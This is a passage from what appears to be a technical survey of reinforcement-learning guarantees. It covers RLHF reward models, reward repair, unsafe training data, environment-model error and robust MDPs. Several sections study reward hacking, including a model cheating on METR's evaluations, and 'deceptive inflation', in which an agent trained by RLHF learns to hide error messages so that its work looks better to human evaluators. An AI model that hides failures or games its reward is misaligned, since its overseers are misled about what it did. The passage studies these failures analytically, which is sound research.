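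The grid study is the cleanest test because neither poor learning nor a change of environment can explain the failures. Booth and colleagues computed nearly optimal policies directly and tested them in the same layouts. With the reward in the example, a reinforcement-learning algorithm guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy would have learned to drink forever.

Pan and colleagues knew both rewards, so they could show that the training reward rose while the intended reward fell. They didn't know how close their networks came to the best possible training reward, and the theorems for finite tables of states don't cover those networks.

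METR's measurements are the least relevant to the theorems because they concern an evaluation's scoring, not the reward OpenAI used in training. The model may have learned to cheat because similar exploits earned reward during training. It may also have received a correct reward in training but behaved differently on METR's tasks, or it may have responded to something in the prompts. Distinguishing these explanations would require OpenAI's training rewards and records of how they scored similar exploits.

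## Does learning the reward from people bring the intended task inside the guarantee?

People often find it easier to say which of two behaviours they prefer than to write a reward function. Someone who watches one boat finish a race and another circle a lagoon can choose between them without assigning points to either. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such choices to train a policy. First, engineers show people pairs of trajectories, ask which is better, and fit a reward function, called a reward model, to the answers. Then a reinforcement-learning algorithm optimizes the policy against the reward model. RLHF is widely used to train language models, where a trajectory is usually one response to a prompt.

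The guarantees from the first section can apply to the second stage, with the reward model as the training reward. They cover the intended task only if the reward model learned in the first stage recovers the reward behind people's choices and that reward is the intended one.

### From choices to returns

Most of the theory assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. If two trajectories have returns G₁ and G₂ under the person's own reward, the person prefers the first with probability

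1 / (1 + e^−(G₁ − G₂))

In this model, people choose evenly between two options with equal returns. They pick the option with the higher return 73 percent of the time when it leads by 1, and 95 percent of the time when it leads by 3. They therefore make mistakes, mostly when the options are close. For example, if finishing the boat race is worth 1 to them and looping is worth 0, they pick looping 27 percent of the time.

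The mistakes are useful because their frequency shows how far apart the returns are. Solving the formula for the difference in returns gives ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. If the person never made a mistake, their choices would show only which option was better.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that the choice probabilities for all pairs of trajectories determine every trajectory's return, up to a constant added to all of them. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best. So, given unlimited comparisons from a person who sees everything that happens and chooses by this model, the optimal policy for the learned reward is also optimal for that person's own reward.

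### Regret in the human's own reward

With a limited number of comparisons, an algorithm has to decide which ones to request. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, give such an algorithm and bound its regret in the person's own score. They assume that this score is a weighted sum of d features of the trajectory. The algorithm knows the features but not the weights. In each of T episodes it does the following:

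1. It estimates the weights from all comparisons so far and works out how uncertain the estimate is.
2. It discards every policy that some other policy beats by more than this uncertainty.
3. From the remaining policies, it picks the two whose expected features differ most in ways that earlier comparisons have tested least.
4. It runs both policies and asks the person which trajectory was better.

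The algorithm never observes a reward. Its regret for an episode is the best policy's expected score minus the average expected score of the two policies it ran. If the transition probabilities are known, the bound on total regret is proportional to d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. If they aren't known, the bound has extra terms that depend on the number of states, the number of actions and the episode length, but it still grows with √T.

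One of the constants, κ, can be very large. It is the reciprocal of the smallest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve over the range of possible scores. κ is about 5 if scores can reach 1, and about 22,000 if they can reach 10. When one trajectory is far better, people choose it almost every time, so each comparison gives little information about how much better it is.

The features can describe a whole trajectory. The owner who wanted the delivery robot to pass two pillars on opposite sides could make that a feature, although no Markov reward on the original states expresses the task.

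This bound covers the intended task if the person's score is the intended reward. The ordinary theorems have no premise connecting the training reward to the intended one. Here the choice model provides that premise, because it assumes that the intended reward generates the comparisons, and regret is measured against that same reward. The no-free-lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues doesn't apply because it allows any corruption of the feedback, while the Bradley-Terry model allows only one kind of random error.

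### Repairing a written reward

Learning a reward entirely from comparisons discards whatever the designer already knew. Preference-Based Reward Repair, the method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, starts from a flawed hand-written reward and learns a correction to add to it. The user also supplies a reference policy, such as a simple heuristic. The method then repeats four steps:

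1. Train a policy on the written reward plus the current correction.
2. Collect trajectories from this policy and from the reference policy.
3. Ask a person to compare trajectories from the two policies.
4. Refit the correction to all the comparisons so far.

Many corrections would fit the same comparisons, so the method favors those that make few changes. If the written reward already ranks a pair of trajectories correctly, the method favors leaving both returns alone. If the written reward ranks them wrongly, the method favors lowering the return of the worse trajectory over raising that of the better one, on the assumption that most reward hacking comes from rewards that are too high somewhere. In the boat race, the written reward gives 0.6 for finishing and 0.9 for looping, but people's choices imply that finishing is worth 1 more than looping. The repair would leave finishing at 0.6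 and lower looping to −0.4. These preferences about corrections weaken over successive rounds, so that the method can still learn when the written reward is too low.

The regret analysis uses the assumptions of Pacchiano and colleagues: finitely many states and actions, Bradley-Terry choices, and returns that are linear in known features, with limits on the size of the features and weights. It also adds a safeguard to the loop. The algorithm compares the current policy with the reference policy only if both could still be optimal and the comparison is nearly as informative as the best available one. Otherwise it compares the pair that Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm would choose. The regret bound is theirs multiplied by a constant that sets how much less informative a comparison may be. The bound doesn't depend on the quality of the written reward, so the theorem does not show that starting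 with a good one reduces the number of comparisons needed.

The evidence for that comes from experiments in a small grid world and three simulations from Pan and colleagues' benchmark.

| Environment | Steps per trajectory | Flaw in the written reward | Policy it leads to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pandemic policy | 192 | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict rules when infections are low |
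| Blood glucose | 5,760 | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health |
| Traffic | 300 | Rewards average speed | Automated cars block the on-ramp |
| Tomato garden | 100 | Tomatoes look watered from the sprinkler square | Never waters all the tomatoes |

In all four, the repaired reward led to a policy that beat the reference policy. The alternatives to repair included learning a reward from scratch and optimizing the flawed reward while staying near the reference policy. Everywhere except in traffic, repair beat every alternative by a statistically significant margin in at least one round. No alternative outperformed repair after the first round of comparisons. Each result averages only three training runs. In the glucose simulation, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, which suggests that the reward still had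 errors that an agent could exploit.

A program made all the comparisons in the experiments, choosing by the Bradley-Terry formula from the intended reward. The experiments tested how efficiently the method uses such choices, but not whether people choose that way. They also left out the safeguard, because computing which policies could still be optimal is intractable in environments this complex. The regret bound therefore does not cover the version tested. A separate theorem for that version guarantees that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, but the theorem assumes error-free comparisons based on regret, and the simulated choices were noisy and based on return.

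### How accurate a reward model has to be

Engineers usually check a reward model by measuring its average error on data like its training data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) investigate when a low average error guarantees low regret. They analyze the distribution of the training data, meaning how often each state-action pair occurs in it.

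They call a data distribution safe, for an error limit ε and a regret limit L, if every reward model with average error at most ε leads only to policies with regret below L. Error is measured as a fraction of the intended reward's range. Regret is proportional, as in Turner's result, so L = 0.1 means a tenth of the gap between the best and worst intended returns.

Their first result is positive. If every state-action pair has some chance of appearing in the data, there is an ε small enough to make the distribution safe. Lukas Fluri, in a summary of the paper, gives a sufficient condition:

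ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns / range of rewards) × (probability of the rarest pair) × L

Take γ = 0.99, a reward range of 1, a return range of 100, a rarest pair with probability one in a million, and L = 0.1. The limit is then

0.01/1.414 × 100 × 0.000001 × 0.1 = 0.00000007

or about 7 in 100 million. This limit cannot be raised by more than a factor of √2 in general.

A small example shows why the limit has to be so low. Suppose a single state has three actions with intended rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the second action makes up one in a million of the training examples. A reward model overrates that action by slightly more than 0.1 and scores the other two correctly. Its average error is just over 10⁻⁷, but the policy that is optimal under this model takes the second action every time and loses 0.1 × 100 = 10 out of a possible 100. The uniform closeness bound in an earlier section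 avoids this problem by limiting the largest error instead of the average.

Ordinary testing would probably miss the mistake. A test set of 100,000 examples drawn from the same distribution has a 90 percent chance of not including the second action. Sampling pairs more evenly helps only up to a point, because in an environment with a million state-action pairs, the rarest one can't have a probability above one in a million.

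### When every data distribution is unsafe

Engineers can't usually train a reward model to such accuracy, so Fluri and colleagues also consider an ε fixed in advance. The data distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and visits only state-action pairs that together make up less than ε of the data. A reward model can give those pairs a very high reward and still stay within the error limit if it is right everywhere else.

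In the three-option boat race from an earlier section, the reference policy looped on 1 percent of plays. Suppose the training data contain the same proportion of loops. A reward model that scores both kinds of finish correctly but gives looping a reward of 1.01 instead of 0 has an average error of only about 0.01, yet its optimal policy always loops.

Collecting more loops would fix this case, but in some environments no choice of data is enough. Suppose at least 1/ε policies each have regret of L or more, and no two share a state-action pair. The shares of the data that cover each policy's pairs add up to at most 1, so at least one policy has a share of ε or less, and a reward model can overrate it. If ε is 1 percent, a hundred such policies are enough to make every data distribution unsafe.

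Fluri argues that chatbots may meet this condition, because they can give a harmful answer in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. Engineers can add examples of one style to the data, but that lowers the other styles' share of the data.

Penalizing a policy for moving away from a reference policy provides only a limited guarantee. If the average error in the learned reward is small enough, the penalized policy is guaranteed to beat the reference policy, provided that every state-action pair appears in the data and the reference policy isn't already the best penalized policy for the intended reward. But for any fixed error limit and penalty weight, a data distribution is unsafe if it gives low enough probability to everything that some worst-case policy does. Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for the usual RLHF method with language models, where the penalty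 compares the policy's response probabilities with the reference policy's. In that setting, the data are unsafe if every prompt has a bad response that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give.

This happens because the penalty grows slowly as responses become rarer. With a penalty weight of λ, the best penalized policy multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose λ is 0.1 and a harmful response has a reference probability of one in a billion. If the reward model scores this response 2.1 above all the others, its probability is multiplied by about 1.3 billion relative to theirs, and the policy gives it 57 percent of the time. If its intended reward is 1 below the others, the reward model's error on it is 3.1, which adds only about 3 billionths to the average error.

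These are worst-case results, so a distribution counts as unsafe if a single bad reward model is possible, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and that nobody has determined how much these failures contribute to errors in practice. He calls the results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. Fluri and colleagues also found an exact test for whether a distribution is safe without a penalty, but it requires knowing the intended reward.

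The results are consistent with the regret bound of Pacchiano and colleagues, which assumes more about the reward and lets the algorithm choose its own data. When the reward depends on a few known features, a model that is wrong about one rare action is also wrong about others that share its features. Their algorithm also requests new comparisons for the policies it is considering. If the estimated reward wrongly favours looping, the algorithm runs a looping policy and the person can reject it. Preference-Based Reward Repair also requests such comparisons, but the version tested represents its correction with a neural network, so its errors are not tied together by a few known features. In both methods, the algorithm must try the bad behaviour, at least in simulation, and a person must recognize it as bad.

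### When people err or disagree

The positive results so far all assume that the intended reward generates people's choices in a known way. But people misjudge some options, and different people want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats both as cases of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model.

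They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model, fitted to unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that people choose an option over each of the others. The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates the same way.

A reward model can rank options correctly even when people's judgements contain errors. Under a mild further condition, the ranking is correct if a person's judgement of each option is its true value plus a random error, and the errors are independent and have the same distribution for all options.

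The order can be wrong if some options are harder to judge than others. In a simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, options have average values from 0 to 1. People judge options below 0.8 correctly. They judge the better options at either twice their value or zero, with equal probability, so these judgements are right on average. But the Borda formula ranks an option with an average value of 0.9 level with one worth 0.4. Comparisons record only which option won, so a win due to a large overestimate counts no more than a narrow win and doesn't make up for the times when the option appears worthless.

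Disagreement between users raises the same problem. In another of their examples, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users have high incomes. Suppose 80 percent of users lose 1 unit of value when the chatbot mentions a grant for low-income students, and the other 20 percent gain 10. Mentioning the grant adds 1.2 units per user on average, but 80 percent of users choose the response without it, so the reward model gives that response a higher score.

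If the low-income students gained 2 units instead of 10, the average would be −0.4 and leaving out the grant would be right, but everyone would still make the same choices. An algorithm given only those choices can't distinguish the two cases, just as the agent in the no-free-lunch theorem can't distinguish a world from its mirror image. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm can always recover the order of average values from comparisons.

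The example assumes that each person reliably picks the option they prefer. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) instead assumes that each person chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model based on their own values, so people with more at stake choose more consistently. It measures the loss as distortion, which is the best achievable average value divided by the trained policy's average value. The bounds on distortion are much less pessimistic under this assumption.

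A designer might want the majority's favourite instead of the highest average, but a Bradley-Terry reward model doesn't guarantee that either. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the option with the highest Borda count may lose to another option head-to-head. Suppose 60 percent of people rank three responses A, B, C, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others with 60 percent of the votes. But B wins 40 percent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C. That averages 70 percent, compared with 60 percent for A, so the reward model puts B first. If C weren't in the data, A would come first. The 60 percent could also put A first by falsely claiming to prefer C to B.

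Siththaranjan and colleagues found signs of hidden context in a real dataset for training chatbots. People had chosen the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. A model trained on all the data scored the harmful response higher for 25 percent of the jailbreaks, compared with 4 percent for a model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons. The second model was useless for judging helpfulness. The researchers then trained a model on all the data to predict a range of scores for each response, and ranked responses by the low end. This reduced the rate from 25 to 13 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 percent. The method detects disagreement and avoids responses that cause it, but the designer still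 has to decide whose preferences should count.

### When people see only part of the behaviour

People who compare an agent's trajectories often see only a summary or a log. Lang and colleagues model a person who infers what happened from these partial observations, then chooses between trajectories according to a Bradley-Terry model, using the expected return under those beliefs. If each state always produces the same observation, standard RLHF learns how good a trajectory looks to this person.

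Their example is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failed one −4, and skipping the installation 0. Installation succeeds half the time, and hiding any error reduces the value by 1. The person believes a success message. When the log is empty, they think there is a 10 percent chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90 percent chance that it skipped the installation, so they value an empty log at 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5.

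| Behaviour | Actual average return | Return as it looks to the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −0.5 |
| Install openly | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide any error | 0.5 | 2.75 |

Even with unlimited comparisons, RLHF would teach the agent to hide errors. Installing without hiding errors would look better to the person only if they believed that more than 80 percent of empty logs concealed a failure.

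Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the agent increases the person's overestimate of its performance. They call the opposite problem overjustification, where the agent gives up some actual return so that the person underestimates its performance less. For example, an agent might print long logs that nobody wants to read, to prove that it did the work. Suppose one policy has the best apparent return but not the best actual return, and a second has the best actual return but not the best apparent return. By the theorem, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with the second.

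Knowing exactly what the person believes does not always solve the problem. In the installation example, a success looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so at most the average value of the two kinds of success can be learned from comparisons. Some reward functions that fit every comparison therefore make hiding errors optimal. Lang and colleagues describe exactly which differences between return functions cannot be learned from the comparisons. In some environments the only such difference is an added constant, so the person's feedback determines the optimal policy.

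They also tested four small cases in which standard RLHF learned a suboptimal policy. Using the correct model of the person's beliefs produced the optimal policy in three of them, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. For real people, the designer would have to estimate those beliefs.

### A written reward as evidence

An agent can also treat the reward that a designer writes as evidence about the intended reward. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. The probability of a written reward is proportional to

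e^(β × intended return of the behaviour it produces in that environment)

where a larger β means a more reliable designer. The agent uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the written reward to a probability for each possible intended reward.

Suppose the designer of the boat race had in mind a track without a lagoon. No boat could loop on that track, so the written reward is no evidence of how much the designer values looping, whatever number it gives looping. The agent therefore stays uncertain about looping. If looping might be worth 0.9 or 0 and finishing is worth 0.6, an agent that chooses the option with the best worst case will finish.

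Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea in a grid world where a robot should reach a target, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The designer's maps had no lava, but lava covered 5 percent of the test maps. In the harder tests, the robot saw 50 numbers for each square instead of its terrain type. A robot that inferred the intended reward and planned for the worst case entered the lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. Both did worse when the designer used a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target. The robot that inferred the reward faced a harder inference problem because it considered only rewards that were linear in the 50 numbers, and the classifier's labels were not linear.

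The method makes the agent avoid anything unfamiliar, including things the designer would have liked. It also requires the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the reward functions the agent considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give no regret bound.

Inverse reward design also relies on the written reward working well in the environment the designer had in mind. In the grid study by Booth and colleagues, 17 percent of the submitted rewards failed even when food and water were in adjacent corners. In OpenAI's boat race, the written reward led the boat to loop in a lagoon that was part of the training track. Under inverse reward design, that looping would count as evidence that the designer wanted it.

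## What if the reward is right but the environment model is wrong?

A policy that is optimal in training for the intended reward can still do badly if the environment where it is deployed behaves differently from the training environment. The greenhouse controller had this problem when its worn pump could moisten dry soil only a quarter of the time.

The environment model is the set of transition probabilities used in training, which may come from a simulator, a model fitted to data, or the real environment before it changed. Convergence and regret theorems hold in that model. To apply them to deployment, we need an assumption about how far the model's transition probabilities are from the real ones.

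### How small errors add up

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved for their analysis of E3, bounds how much any policy's return can differ between two MDPs whose rewards and transition probabilities are close. E3 builds a model from its own experience, and Kearns and Singh used the lemma to work out how often the agent must visit a state before it can rely on the model there. More visits make E3's model more accurate, but longer training in a simulator does not make the simulator more accurate, because the extra data describe only the simulator.

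Assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are the same in both environments. For each state and action, the model puts at most a share δ of the probability on the wrong next states. In the form that Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, take as their starting point, the lemma limits the difference in any policy's return to

γδ / (1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the number of steps at which an error can occur, and the other from the return that each error puts at risk. With γ = 0.99 and a 1 percent error per step, the limit is 99. The highest possible return is 100, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

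Lobel and Parr prove a better bound by tracking how far the two environments still agree about where the agent is:

1. The agent starts in the same state in both environments, so the overlap between the two distributions over states is 1.
2. Each step preserves at least a share 1 − δ of the overlap. With δ = 0.01, at least 0.99 to the power t remains after t steps, which is about half after 69 steps.
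3. The overlapping part earns the same reward in both environments. The rest can differ by at most 1 per unit of probability.
4. Adding up the discounted differences gives a limit of 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

The older proof adds a fresh error at every step, even after most of the probability has already drifted apart. Its limit can therefore exceed the highest possible return. These are the limits for δ = 0.01:

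| γ | Highest possible return | Older limit | Lobel and Parr's limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

Lobel and Parr also show that no tighter limit is possible. In their example, one environment gives a reward of 1 per step forever, while the other has a small chance at each step of moving to a state that gives no reward. With γ = 0.99 and a 1 percent chance, the returns are 100 and 50.3.

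A policy trained in the wrong model can fall short of the best policy by twice the model's error in valuing a single policy, because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one that training selects. A 1 percent error per step therefore allows a loss of 99.5 out of 100.

Losses of nearly this size can occur. Suppose a mining robot can earn 1 per step by digging or 0.02 per step by surveying. In reality, it can do either forever. The simulator wrongly includes a 1 percent chance per step that digging causes a collapse, after which the robot earns nothing. It also wrongly includes a 1 percent chance per step that surveying uncovers a rich seam, after which the robot earns 1 per step forever.

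| Policy | Return in the simulator | Real return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always dig | 50.3 | 100 |
| Always survey | 50.8 | 2 |

An algorithm that converges to the optimal policy in this simulator will survey forever and lose 98.

Most errors change a policy's return by much less than the worst case. Jamieson's lecture slides for a University of Washington course give the lemma as an exact equation. The difference between a policy's returns in the two environments is γ times a sum over state-action pairs. Each term multiplies the policy's visits to that pair in one environment by how much the error changes the expected value of the next state, with value measured in the other environment.

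For the worn pump, only dry soil contributes to the sum. Under the policy "pump only when dry", starting from moist soil, the soil is dry for 5.8 of the ten discounted hours. In each of these hours, the wear shifts a probability of 0.75 from moist soil to dry soil, which is worth 0.69 less. The return therefore falls by 0.9 × 5.8 × 0.75 × 0.69, or about 2.7, from 6.9 to 4.2. Lobel and Parr's limit for an error this large is 8.7, but the actual loss is smaller because the controller can usually make the soil moist again within a few hours.

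### Policies that do better only in the model

A designer may not need a model that predicts returns accurately if it ranks policies correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* examines when a model does this. For a given reward and set of policies, the paper calls two transition models exploitable if some policy has a higher return than another under one model but a lower return under the other. This is the definition of a hackable pair of reward functions, applied to transition models instead.

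The working pump and the worn pump are exploitable:

| Policy, starting from moist soil | Working pump | Worn pump |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pump only when dry | 6.90 | 4.19 |
| Pump when dry, and with probability 0.1 when moist | 6.76 | 4.23 |
| Pump always | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The paper proves that this is almost unavoidable. If the set of policies contains an open set, two transition models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof for rewards doesn't carry over, because a change in transition probabilities changes the visit distributions themselves. The paper uses a different argument:

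1. Solving the value equations, as in the greenhouse, gives each policy's return as a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. Return therefore changes smoothly as the action probabilities change.
2. At any policy, each model has a direction of change that raises return fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change raises return under one model and lowers it under the other. The first two rows of the table show such a change.
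3. If the two directions agree throughout the open set, the polynomial form forces them to agree for all policies. The two models then rank all policies in the same order.

As with rewards, considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't avoid the problem. The theorem matters for methods such as Dreamer and MuZero, which train agents using learned models of the environment. Developers usually judge such a model by its prediction accuracy or the agent's performance, and a model with small prediction errors can still rank some policies wrongly. However, the theorem counts every reversal, even one as small as the 0.04 in the table.

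Restricting the designer to a few policies doesn't solve the problem. The working and worn pumps are exploitable even if the only options are "pump only when dry" and "pump always". For rewards, the corrected theorem of Skalse and colleagues guarantees that most finite policy sets allow some imperfect reward that never reverses a preference. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample to the same claim about transition models. Of its three policies, one earns the full reward in both of two states, one earns it in only one of them, and one earns nothing in either. Their returns have the same order whatever the transition probabilities, so no model can rank the policies differently, safely or not.

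This counterexample is harmless in practice because every model gives the right ranking. It shows only that the guarantee for rewards has no direct equivalent for models. The paper leaves open which conditions on a finite policy set would provide such an equivalent.

### A safe horizon

The paper also defines a version that ignores small reversals. Two models are ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and the difference in return is more than ε under each model. From Lobel and Parr's bound, the paper derives a safe horizon. For rewards between 0 and 1, no set of policies makes the models ε-exploitable if 1/(1 − γ) is at most

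½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With a 1 percent error per step and ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps, which corresponds to γ = 0.91. To plan over 100 steps with the same ε, the designer needs a model with about 0.01 percent error per step. A horizon nine times as long requires a model about a hundred times as accurate. The paper also gives a simpler, slightly more cautious rule, √(ε/δ), which yields 10 steps in the first case.

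Avoiding ε-exploitation isn't enough to keep losses below ε. The mining robot's simulator favours surveying by only 0.5, so the simulator and reality are not 1-exploitable, yet the robot loses 98. Staying within the safe horizon gives a stronger guarantee. No policy's return then differs by more than ε between the simulator and reality, so by Lobel and Parr's doubling argument the trained policy loses at most 2ε.

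A designer can meet the condition by training with a smaller discount factor. With a horizon of 11 steps, digging has a value of 10 in the mining simulator and surveying has a value of 1.2, so the robot learns to dig. But a smaller discount factor also changes the objective. A reward 50 steps away counts for 0.61 of its value when γ = 0.99 and for less than 0.01 when γ = 0.91, so the robot would neglect any task whose reward takes this long to arrive.

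### Regret that grows with every episode

An agent that keeps learning in deployment can correct its model only if its class of possible models includes a good one. Li and Yang (2023), in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, study algorithms whose class doesn't contain the real environment or its optimal value function. Neural networks of a fixed size are an example of such a class if none of them fits exactly.

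For K episodes, Li and Yang bound regret by an amount of order

√K + ζK

multiplied by a factor that depends on the episode length and the complexity of the class, and leaving out logarithms. Here ζ measures the error of the best model in the class. Without the common factor, ζ = 0.01 gives these values:

| Episodes | √K | ζK | Sum per episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.02 |
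| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.011 |

The first term comes from limited data, and its contribution to the average loss goes to zero, but the second remains however long the agent learns. Li and Yang describe the bound as almost optimal in both ζ and K, so better algorithms cannot remove the linear term in general.

Earlier analyses of such algorithms measured the largest error over all states and actions. Li and Yang require only that the error be small on average over the state-action pairs that a policy reaches, so the model may be badly wrong about situations that rarely occur. They also give a version of the algorithm that doesn't need to know ζ in advance. The type of error matters too. They cite a 2019 result by Du and colleagues in which even a small error in approximating the value function can make the amount of data needed grow exponentially.

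The linear term is a worst case, and some problems avoid it. In Banerjee and Gopalan's robust bandit problems, the fitted model is wrong about the payouts but right about which machine is best, and regret grows only as √T. A frozen policy's regret can still grow linearly once the environment has changed which policy is best. The greenhouse controller loses 1/6 per hour with the worn pump, or 1,000 over 6,000 hours.

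### Preparing for a set of environments

A designer who doesn't trust a single environment model can train for several at once. In a robust MDP, the designer chooses a nominal model, such as a simulator, and an uncertainty set of transition models around it. The algorithm searches for the policy whose worst-case return across the set is highest. If the real environment belongs to the set, the policy earns at least that worst-case return.

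Suppose the grower expects wear and allows for any pump that moistens dry soil with probability between 1/4 and 1. The worst pump in this set is the worn one, so the robust policy is to always pump.

| Pump in deployment | In the set? | Pump only when dry | Pump always |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Works as in training | Yes | 6.90 | 5.00 |
| Moistens dry soil a quarter of the time | Yes | 4.19 | 5.00 |
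| Has the same wear, and no longer helps moist soil stay moist | No | 4.19 | 2.10 |

The robust policy is guaranteed to return 5.00 from moist soil with any pump in the set. If the pump never wears out, the ordinary policy would have returned more, 6.90. The third pump is outside the set, and with it the robust policy earns less than half of the guaranteed return and less than the ordinary policy.

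The grower could choose a larger set, such as every transition model that moves up to three quarters of the probability for each state and action. This set includes all three pumps, but also much worse ones. The best worst-case return is now only 2.65, achieved by the policy "pump only when dry". With the worn pump, that policy earns 4.19, which is above the guaranteed minimum, but always pumping would earn 5.00. Robustness guarantees a minimum return across the set, but the policy can still have high regret in the actual environment.

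Which models the set contains also depends on how the distance between models is measured. Many papers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if the alternative model allows an outcome that the nominal model rules out. The working pump never leaves dry soil dry, but the worn pump can, so a set defined by this divergence excludes the worn pump however large the designer makes the permitted distance.

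*Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2025; revised October 2026) adapts Q-learning to sets of environment models that can move up to a share σ of the nominal model's transition probability for each state and action. The agent gathers experience in the nominal environment. When it reaches a state with a high estimated value, the algorithm sometimes updates as if the agent had reached a fixed, worse state. In the greenhouse, the algorithm would sometimes treat moist soil as dry. It makes these replacements just often enough for the average update to match the worst model in the set.

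If the algorithm can sample any state-action pair from a simulator, it needs a number of samples of order

SA / (ε²(1 − γ)³ × max(1 − γ, σ))

up to logarithmic factors, to estimate all the optimal worst-case values to within ε. The corresponding bound for ordinary Q-learning is SA / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴). With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, the robust bound is ten times lower, so robustness costs the designer return without requiring more data. The best possible bound is lower still by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 in this case. An existing algorithm achieves it, but has to store a full transition model, whereas Jiao and Li's algorithm stores only a table of values.

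They prove a similar bound for an agent that learns from one continuous run. The bound depends on how often the run reaches the rarest state-action pair and how long it takes to settle into its long-term pattern. In both settings, all the data come from the nominal environment, so the designer can't use them to tell whether σ is large enough to include the real one and has to find out another way, for example by testing worn pumps.

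### Using an inaccurate simulator to explore

A simulator can help even when its best policy fails in reality. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) uses the simulator to learn how to explore. Engineers train a set of policies in simulation to reach many situations, then use these policies to collect data in the real environment. A simple algorithm learns the task from that data.

The paper proves that for low-rank MDPs, whose transition probabilities depend on a limited number of features, the amount of real data this method needs grows polynomially. Transferring the simulator's best policy directly, or learning without a simulator, can require exponentially more. The paper also tests the method on robotic simulators and a real robot.

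To see where an exponential difference can come from, suppose a robot must make 20 correct two-way choices in a row before it earns any reward. Random exploration succeeds about once in a million attempts. If a simulator teaches the robot a policy that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, that policy is still poor, but it produces enough successes for the robot to learn from.

This gives the engineer real data to correct the simulator's errors. It also requires the robot to try things in the real environment, where some mistakes may be permanent.

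### Unrecoverable mistakes

Many guarantees for learning in the real environment assume that the agent can always recover. UCRL2's bound requires a finite diameter, and episodic theorems assume that the environment restarts after each episode. Kearns and Singh mention earlier work by Fiechter that gives the agent a "reset" button, which returns it to a starting state at any time.

Suppose plants in the greenhouse can die, after which the controller receives no more reward. The diameter is then infinite, so UCRL2's bound no longer applies. Kearns and Singh extend E3 to such environments by changing the benchmark. In one version, the benchmark is the return that the best policy achieves from its least favourable starting state. If the plants can already be dead at the start, this return is zero for every policy, so a controller that kills the plants still meets the benchmark. In the discounted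 version, E3 must end with a policy that is nearly optimal from the current state, and every policy meets that condition once the plants are dead.

No algorithm can avoid the problem entirely if it has to learn by trying. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.5 per step. The first pull of a second lever leads permanently to a state that gives either 1 or 0 per step, and the agent can only find out which by pulling it. If the agent first pulls the second lever after k of T steps, it loses 0.5k when that lever is good and 0.5(T − k) when it is bad. The two losses add up to 0.5T whatever k is, so in one of the two cases every agent has a regret of at least 0.25T, which is linear in T.

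Even when the agent can always recover, a regret bound allows accidents during learning. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the bound is 1,000, the agent may cause up to 1,000 accidents that each reduce reward by one unit. A heavier penalty does not reduce this number. If each accident reduces reward by 10,000 units, the range of rewards is 10,000 times as wide, so UCRL2's bound grows by the same factor and still permits 1,000 accidents.

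### Agents that try everything

Strong asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement than low regret. An agent meets it if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, the value of its policy approaches the best value available from its current position. An agent that has fallen into a trap can still meet this standard, because it only has to do as well as any agent could from there. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents Inq, an agent that meets the standard and explores more when it expects to learn more.

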